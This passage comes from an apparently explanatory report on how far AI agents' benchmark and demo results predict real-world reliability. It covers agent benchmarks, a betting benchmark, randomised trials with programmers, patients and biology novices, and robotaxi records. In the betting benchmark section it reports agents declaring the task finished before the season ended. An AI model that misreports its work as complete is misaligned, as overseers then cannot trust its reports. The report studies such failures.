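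| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the same occupation, without labels | Trained evaluators and specialists, who knew which work was the human reference |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Both sets of scores come from models that developers have since replaced several times, so neither shows what agents can do now. The difference between the scores is still worth explaining, because it could recur with newer models. Both tests included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of models cannot explain it.

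The common explanation that GDPval's tasks are well specified and real work is not is partly right. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context into each request, and models did worse when given less of it. But Mazeika and colleagues also made sure that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project. The agent could not ask a client for clarification in either test.

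The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval includes some video and design files, but much of it consists of office documents, spreadsheets and slides. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately went beyond writing, research and software, where they thought models were already fairly good, and included architecture, animation, product design and games. An agent has to look at such work, or play it, to know whether it is right, and many agents could not check their own results. One delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly creative jobs with sound or images, such as logos and game sound effects, along with some writing and data collection. Mazeika and colleagues observe that many of these relied on skills where models were already stronger, such as processing text and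 creating images.

Longer projects are also harder because a client needs every part. The evaluators found something missing or cut short in 35.7% of deliveries and corrupted or empty files in 17.6%. The standard of success is also a little stricter, because a client can refuse two poor reports, whereas an expert comparing them can still prefer the machine's.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker support for the evaluations than it appears. When nearly every delivery fails, even careless evaluators can agree most of the time. Two people who each accepted 3% of the deliveries at random would agree 94% of the time. The descriptions of the failures are better evidence, because rejecting an empty file, for example, doesn't require fine judgement.

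Neither benchmark is a fair sample of all work on a computer. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data or talking to other people. Mazeika and colleagues left out teamwork and client contact, which probably made their test easier. They also left out work their review website could not display, such as back-end programming, and this probably made the test harder. A score close to zero also makes progress hard to see. When the evaluators compared agents with one another instead of with freelancers, newer models generally did better than older ones, though almost all their work was still unacceptable.

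### Running the same task five times

An expert who accepts a piece of work has judged one run of the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempted the same tasks five times each. The tasks were 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after the researchers discarded 24 that contained errors.

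They borrowed their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which a good average is not enough. They divide it into four parts and use twelve measures in total. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing each time. Robustness is whether it still works when a request is reworded, a data format changes or a tool fails. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded. Safety covers how often it breaks rules, such as by charging a customer the wrong amount, and how much harm results.

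For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the consistency of its results is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Consistency equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

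Over the two years of model releases, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones on GAIA. Models that could do a task often did not complete it every time, and some remained sensitive to rewording even though they handled tool failures well. Their confidence scores became better calibrated, so tasks given 80% confidence succeeded closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA the scores did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones any better than before, which a user would need in order to check only the doubtful answers.

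Part of the slow improvement comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose a newer model succeeds half the time at a task that the older one always failed. The consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0, although every user would prefer the newer model. The overall score also gives credit for taking the same steps in each run, which matters to an auditor but not to someone who only wants the right answer. Most models already scored close to the maximum for coping with broken tools and changed formats, so these parts of the average had little room to rise.

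Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as subjective design choices. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends on these choices, because the two are on different scales and other definitions would give other rates of progress, although the finding that agents often fail at tasks they can do does not. The researchers also tested each benchmark with only one harness.

### Easy questions

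A failed run on a difficult task may mean only that the task was close to the limit of what the model can do. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by using questions that most people can answer. The researchers wrote 544 questions, in groups of four closely related versions, and gave them to 18 models. In one question, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them.

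The top five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success among several tries was enough, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right across repeated runs and the related versions. The gap between the lenient and strict scores was much larger for the weakest models, at up to 80 points. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result.

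Kelly and colleagues selected for failure, so these figures make chatbots look worse than a random sample of easy questions would. They began with mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would seem absurd. This is the opposite of how a launch video is made, where successes are selected. The best models still scored 96–98%, which suggests that they do even better on ordinary easy questions.

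The selection of questions also affects the trend in scores. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models had made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. The five models used to filter the questions date from the first half of 2026. A newer model with different weaknesses would do better on those questions even if it made as many mistakes overall, so some of the progress may not carry over to other questions.

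The exam is most useful for showing where models make mistakes. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This result is more worrying for a company whose agent reads photographs of damaged parcels than for one whose agent sorts emails.

### A season of bets

Consistency matters most when an early mistake cannot be undone. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave models a sum of money to bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models received decades of results, individual player statistics and real bookmakers' odds. They had to build their own forecasting programs, place at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays and make the money grow. Five models each played the season five times.

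| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Gemini made a profit of a third betting over a season in its best run and lost everything in its worst, so someone who saw only the best run would get a misleading picture of its ability. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, each by a different model, so three companies could each have advertised a model that made money from betting.

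The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to stake. If a bet pays r pounds of profit for each pound staked, and the chance of winning is p, the rule says to stake this share of the money:

f = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

At even odds (r = 1) and with a 55% chance of winning, the rule recommends staking 10%. Doing this for 120 bets in a row should typically produce a gain of about 82%. But if the real chance is 50%, the same stakes typically lead to a loss of about 45%. Because a forecasting error of five percentage points can turn a large profit into a large loss, professional gamblers often stake only a fraction of what the rule recommends.

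On the bets they placed, all five models' forecasts were less accurate on average than the bookmakers' odds, so the three profitable runs were probably due mostly to luck. The test may be unfair, since most people also lose money to bookmakers and the odds included a margin of about 5% in the bookmakers' favour. But the rules allowed penny bets, and an agent that placed one every matchday would have kept nearly all its money and beaten every model's average result. One GPT-5.4 run did switch to penny bets after concluding that it had no advantage.

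Many of the losses came from mistakes in carrying out the task that were unrelated to football. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for the Kelly rule but never used it, and one of its runs ended when it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. In 8 of the 25 runs, a model declared the task finished before the season ended. Models lost 11.1% on average in runs where they kept updating their forecasts and 70.0% in runs where they never did, although the stronger models were also the ones that updated.

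A single season is a small sample, and all the runs used the same matches. Grady and colleagues therefore asked people who had worked at betting funds to draw up a 52-point list of good practices. A score on this list depends less on luck than the final balance does. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 26.5% of the points.

### What retries, checks and feedback recover

Defenders of AI agents can reply that almost nobody has to use them this way. A user can try again, tell the agent to check its work, or point out problems and ask for another version. METR's maintainers might well have merged many of the rejected patches after one round of comments.

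Retries fix many failures when the failures are random and someone can recognise the right answer. On Google DeepMind's exam, they fixed every failure for the top five models, at least by the lenient score. They help much less when something about the situation causes the failure, because the next attempt meets the same obstacle. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave agents the same tasks in a tidy setting and in one with everyday complications, such as a message from another person that contradicts the user. For 12 of the 13 models that made four attempts, the best of four in the complicated setting was still worse than a single attempt in the tidy one. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 44% with four attempts in the complicated setting and 93% with one in the tidy setting. Some tasks don't allow retries at all, such as a betting season in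 which the agent has lost its money.

Automatic checking fixes some faults better than others. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them. The share of runs in which it looked at its own pages rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. But the share of its slide presentations with glaring formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%, and its win rate against the professionals rose by only five percentage points.

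Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a different harness and a library of more than 30 research papers, but these did not help, and Claude did not read all the papers thoroughly. Its returns were better when they gave it the experts' list of good practices. The evidence is weak because each set-up had only three runs, but it suggests that the model could use good advice more easily than it could find it.

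Human review can make even an unreliable system worthwhile, as long as checking is cheap compared with doing the work. Patwardhan and colleagues examine a simple arrangement in which an expert tries the model, checks the result and does the job personally if the result is no good. If checking takes R hours, the job takes H hours, and the model's work is acceptable with probability w, the expected time with one try is:

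expected time = R + (1 − w) × H

With GDPval's seven-hour tasks, an hour of checking and a 47.6% chance of success, the expected time is 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. The saving is much smaller for the Remote Labor Index. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a delivery, and with a 2.5% chance of success the expected time falls from 28.9 hours to 28.4. Even this is optimistic, because Manus succeeded mainly at cheaper projects, which were probably shorter. If it saved only 1.2% of the hours, equal to its share of the total price, the client would gain about ten minutes per project.

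The formula makes the model look better than it is by assuming that the expert notices every fault, and worse by assuming that the expert can use nothing from a failed attempt. METR's study gives some idea of how far off the second assumption could be, since many patches needed only tidying, which a maintainer could do faster than writing the whole patch.

Rabanser and colleagues make a practical distinction between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. They think one reason programmers adopted AI assistants so widely, despite the assistants' mistakes, is that programmers review the output. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant, but it would be unacceptable if it issued refunds without anyone checking them.

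The largest unknown in these results is how much human feedback would improve the AI systems' work, because no judge in METR's study, GDPval or the Remote Labor Index could send work back with comments. METR suggests measuring this by comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, including every round of review.

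## Randomised trials with people using AI

The maintainers and evaluators in the previous studies judged work that a model had produced alone. Most people use AI differently. They ask for help, decide what to do with the answer and often ask again. A randomised trial measures whether this improves their results. Researchers let chance decide who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the outcomes:

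effect of access = average result with AI − average result without AI

Outside a trial, comparing programmers who use AI with those who don't can mislead, because those who choose to use it may be more skilled or may use it only for easy jobs. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly across the two groups, apart from chance imbalances, which tend to shrink as the groups grow.

Demonstrations and benchmarks usually don't compare people using AI with people working without it. A chatbot can give an excellent answer but add little if the user could have found the answer just as quickly with a web search. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define a system's utility as the change it makes in a person's ability to reach a goal. This change can be negative, as it was in the best-known trial of AI in software.

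### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. On average, they had worked for five years on their open-source projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

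The researchers measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On a job that would take two hours without AI, they expected to save 29 minutes but took about 23 minutes longer. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

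In the raw data, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts the programmers had made before the coin flip. Adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%. Such a large adjustment shows that luck can matter a lot with 246 tasks, although a slowdown also appeared under other methods of analysis.

The programmers could ignore the AI when they thought it would not help, so access to it need not have slowed them down. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects well enough to need little help. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making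 major changes to clean up its code. In screen recordings of tasks with AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output and another 4% waiting for it.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) tested programmers on a different kind of task, writing a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Access to the assistant GitHub Copilot reduced the time they took by 56%, according to Becker and colleagues. The task required no knowledge of an existing project, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs. The result is compatible with that of Becker and colleagues, who say their finding does not rule out large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

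They also had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for several of these projects without help. The agents typically left out documentation and tests or broke the projects' style rules, as some of the patches in METR's maintainer review did. A demonstration of such an agent could therefore have been honest even while the programmers who knew the projects best were slower with AI.

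The trial is stronger evidence about people's judgement than about AI in general. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust summary than "AI slows down developers". The programmers were good at predicting which jobs would take longest, and were wrong mainly about what difference AI would make.

### The same trial with newer tools

In August 2025 METR started a second trial, when more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original 16 programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimate that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result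 on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

The larger problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, because being assigned to do it without AI would be too painful.

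Withholding even a few jobs that AI would greatly shorten can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour jobs on which AI makes no difference, and one job that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the programmer submits only the ten two-hour jobs, the trial will show no saving.

Other problems affected the estimates. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Programmers who ran an agent on one job while working on another found it hard to say how long either had taken.

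METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that recent models appear to cause "material acceleration", but the fuller account calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. By early 2026, AI was therefore probably saving experienced open-source programmers time, and more on average than the 4% and 18% in the trial.

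Surveys suggest a much larger benefit, but they are less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean a time saving of 67%. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. Value probably rises less than speed because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing, such as building an interactive display of their data.

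Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people with the most extreme answers, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Subtracting the first trial's 40-point error would not correct the survey, because that error came from 16 people using older tools. The true time saving for programmers like those in METR's trials probably lies between the trial's estimates and the survey's threefold speed-up.

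### Members of the public with symptoms

In medicine, the gap between a model's own performance and its users' was much larger. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had three doctors write ten scenarios, including one about a student who develops a sudden, severe headache. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

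The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly gave them one of three chatbots or none. People without a chatbot could use whatever they normally would at home, and most relied on web searches or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that it still did so in fewer than half of cases. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not detectably different from the control group.

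Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the correct answers had gone.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

About 26 percentage points of the drop occurred before the model had mentioned any relevant condition, often because users left out important facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

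The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

At least another 34 points were lost because users left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

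Tests without human participants would not have revealed these problems. The models usually passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of users succeeded. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

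The models received a complete case written by doctors, while the users had to decide which details to pass on. The two results are therefore not quite comparable, which is one reason not to treat 94.9% as an estimate of the help a patient would get. The participants were imagining their symptoms and received £2.25 each, so people who were ill might have tried harder or described their symptoms better. Since the control group worked under the same conditions, this affects the overall success rates more than the comparison between the groups. The scenarios covered common conditions, and chatbots might be more useful for rare ones that people would struggle to find by searching.

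### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Language models do better than experts on several written tests of biology, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models help beginners do practical laboratory work. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

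The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

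This is very weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but both were far lower. At the rate observed in the control group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They were wrong about how many people would succeed, but the ratio they expected, 2.25, lies within the confidence interval.

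The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The time saving was statistically significant, but the difference in success rates narrowly missed significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

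Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. A modest benefit is therefore most likely, but the trial is also compatible with moderate harm or a large benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that the main test was uninformative, so the finding needs confirmation.

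AI helped most where participants needed step-by-step instructions. It was less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI sent their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but their requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like.

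During the trial, participants who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The programmers in METR's first trial, however, were still optimistic about AI after using it for months. Failed experiments may have given the beginners clearer feedback than the programmers got, because a programmer who finishes a job with AI doesn't see how long it would have taken without it.

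### How the benefit gets lost

Participants in the three trials faced different obstacles, partly because they had different levels of expertise. The programmers knew things about their projects that the model lacked and that would have taken time to explain. The patients and beginners, however, did not know how to ask for or assess information that the models could supply. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, but heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

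Experts are better at recognising a bad answer, but checking takes time, and some of that work may fall on other people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that code review became a bottleneck when companies adopted AI agents.

Even experts do not always use AI well. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and another in which AI did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. The doctors apparently rejected correct advice or accepted incorrect advice.

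Leaving the model to work alone, as such results might suggest, would be sensible only where it is still accurate on the cases it will actually receive, with the information real patients provide. Other work requires a person. A language model cannot handle cells, so its success rate alone in Hong and colleagues' laboratory would have been zero, although it probably helped people there. A model's performance alone can therefore be much higher or much lower than what people achieve with it.

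### Trials of older models

By late 2026, the models tested in all three trials were more than a year old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, after developers had replaced the models several times. Citing the 19% slowdown as a fact about current programming tools is the same kind of mistake as treating a demonstration as typical. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might soon speed up the same programmers on the same projects.

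METR's second trial supports this warning. The 16 programmers in the first trial were an estimated 19% slower with AI, while the ten who returned for the second were an estimated 18% faster. If the two results were independent, a change this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. That calculation is rough because the ten appear in both results and may have differed from the six who did not return. But the withheld tasks probably made the improvement look smaller than it was.

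A newer pilot trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), found a clear gain from one model to another. Participants all had to speed up the same program, which fine-tuned a model (gave an existing model further training). METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

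This design avoids the main problems of METR's second trial. Participants cannot withhold tasks, because there is only one, and nobody has to work without AI. But the trial does not show how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI, or whether the gain would extend to other work. Making a program faster suits AI well because a computer can measure every improvement. The 1.8-fold speedup also covers only people's active time, so the whole project was not necessarily 1.8 times faster from start to finish. METR published the result as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

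The objection that trials are out of date is therefore strong for software, but harder to assess for medicine and biology without repeats of those trials. Better models would remove some of the obstacles. A chatbot that asked the right follow-up questions would depend less on what patients think to mention, and one that gave a single correct diagnosis would spare them from choosing among several. Hong and colleagues say that newer biology tools also make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and they caution against using their results to estimate the worst that current systems could enable.

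A model that scores better on its own does not necessarily give its users better results. In Bean and colleagues' trial, Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions when it had the full scenario, and Command R+ was the worst. In conversations with participants, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether patients will benefit.

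METR also expects trials that compare AI with no AI to become more expensive as the tools improve, because participants will lose more time on the tasks they do without AI. It is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay and studying records of how programmers use AI in their ordinary work.

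## Records from deployed systems

Nobody has to give up AI to produce records of ordinary use, so these records avoid a problem that spoiled METR's second trial. They also include failures that no demonstrator would choose to show. Self-driving cars have the longest such record. About 25 years passed between the first impressive long drives and the first driverless taxi service open to the public.

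### Early drives and predicted dates

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University travelled about 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. By 2010 engineers on Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, had completed ten 100-mile routes in California without taking over from the car. But they needed only one clean run on each route and could start again after a failure, so the runs showed that the car could complete each route but not how reliably it would do so.

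Tesla's best-known demonstration overstated what its car could do. The October 2016 video stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Fortune (2023) describes the car flawlessly navigating side streets, a highway and a parking lot. In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's Autopilot software, testified about the video in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, he said that the car had used 3D mapping on a predetermined route, that drivers had taken control in test runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself.

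Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. This reasoning treats a demonstration as a first step toward the full capability, and Tesla did eventually run driverless taxis. But that took more than nine years and different computers and software, so it didn't help people who bought a car because of the video.

Executives had expected self-driving cars much sooner than they arrived. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Tesla chief executive Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million driverless taxis by the following year. General Motors planned to launch a driverless taxi service in 2019. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general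 public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team from 2017 to 2022, attributed the delay to a "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% has three. In Karpathy's experience, each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

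If w is the work needed for one nine and f is the failure rate, the rule amounts to:

total work = w × log₁₀(1/f)

A goal of one failure in a million attempts requires a success rate of 99.9999%, or six nines. If each nine takes the same amount of work, a demonstration that works 90% of the time still has five-sixths of the work remaining, even though it looks nine-tenths finished. Progress also becomes hard to see, because the second nine raises the success rate by 9 percentage points and the third by only 0.9, although each cuts failures tenfold.

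The rule is one engineer's summary of his experience, and nobody has shown that it holds in general. Later nines could take more work, because rare failures are harder to find and study. Proving reliability certainly gets harder, since each added nine requires ten times as many attempts without a failure. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the same 3/n rule as for runs of failures, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate.

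### Robotaxis in late 2026

By December 2026 Waymo operated in 15 markets. Earlier that year it had reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It had opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

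Waymo calculates that in 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% (841) fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Waymo produced the comparison, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data. It also reports analysts' caution that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The figures are much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths, because average human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over that distance.

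Waymo's cars have no driver, but remote staff help when a car gets stuck. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analyses data from the state regulator for July to September 2026. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California in those months and needed remote help 161,824 times, or about 4 times per 100 rides. It reported 201 collisions, or about one per 20,000 rides, counting any contact however minor. Waymo's reliability is therefore four nines if only collisions count as failures, but between one and two nines if requests for help do.

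The reliability of Waymo's cars also depends on the type of road. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction zone and another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026). It had already stopped using freeways for more than two months earlier that year, resuming at the end of July. A Bulgarian news report, Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), quotes a state official as saying that similar incidents had occurred in May, so the first suspension apparently did not fix the problem. Waymo compares its crash rates with human benchmarks for surface streets, and its excellent results there were a poor guide to how the cars would handle roadworks on a freeway.

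Tesla's record is much shorter. It opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began offering rides without one in January 2026. Even then, a second car seemed to be following, according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*. By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, as Bonk (2026) reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Tesla then introduced the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, first in Austin and then, in November, in Dallas. Elluswamy, now Tesla's AI software chief, had announced in October that Dallas would be next, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

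On 3 September Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven a million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo drives that far in about three days in California alone. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have roughly four injury crashes per million miles, so Tesla's first million miles were too few to show whether its cars were safer than people. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues from federal reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its mileage, and counts five interventions by remote operators. This criticism is also limited by the shortage of data, because a handful of crashes can change the rate a great deal over so few miles.

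### How far the comparison extends

By 2020, the promised dates for driverless taxis had passed, but Waymo's were working within a few years. Waymo is a selected success, however. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors gave up on driverless taxis two years later. A forecaster who uses only Waymo as a precedent learns that a long delay can end in real deployment, but not how often it does.

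Much other work can tolerate more failures than driving. Suppose a success is worth B, a failure costs L, and the alternative is to do without the system. Using it is then worthwhile if its success rate p satisfies:

p > L / (B + L)

If discarding a bad email draft takes a tenth of the time that a good draft saves, a writing assistant saves time overall with a success rate of just over 9%. If a failure does a thousand times as much harm as a success does good, the system needs to succeed about 99.9% of the time. People can also start using a writing assistant without a regulator's permission and check a draft before sending it, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car cannot review each turn before the car makes it.

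Karpathy thinks important software is closer to driving than to drafting emails, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. This is true of some code, though programmers can usually test a change before releasing it. Driving is also a single job with fairly similar rules everywhere. Office work is harder to automate in this respect, because an office assistant has to do many different jobs, and high reliability at one does not guarantee it at the next.

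### More code, somewhat more software

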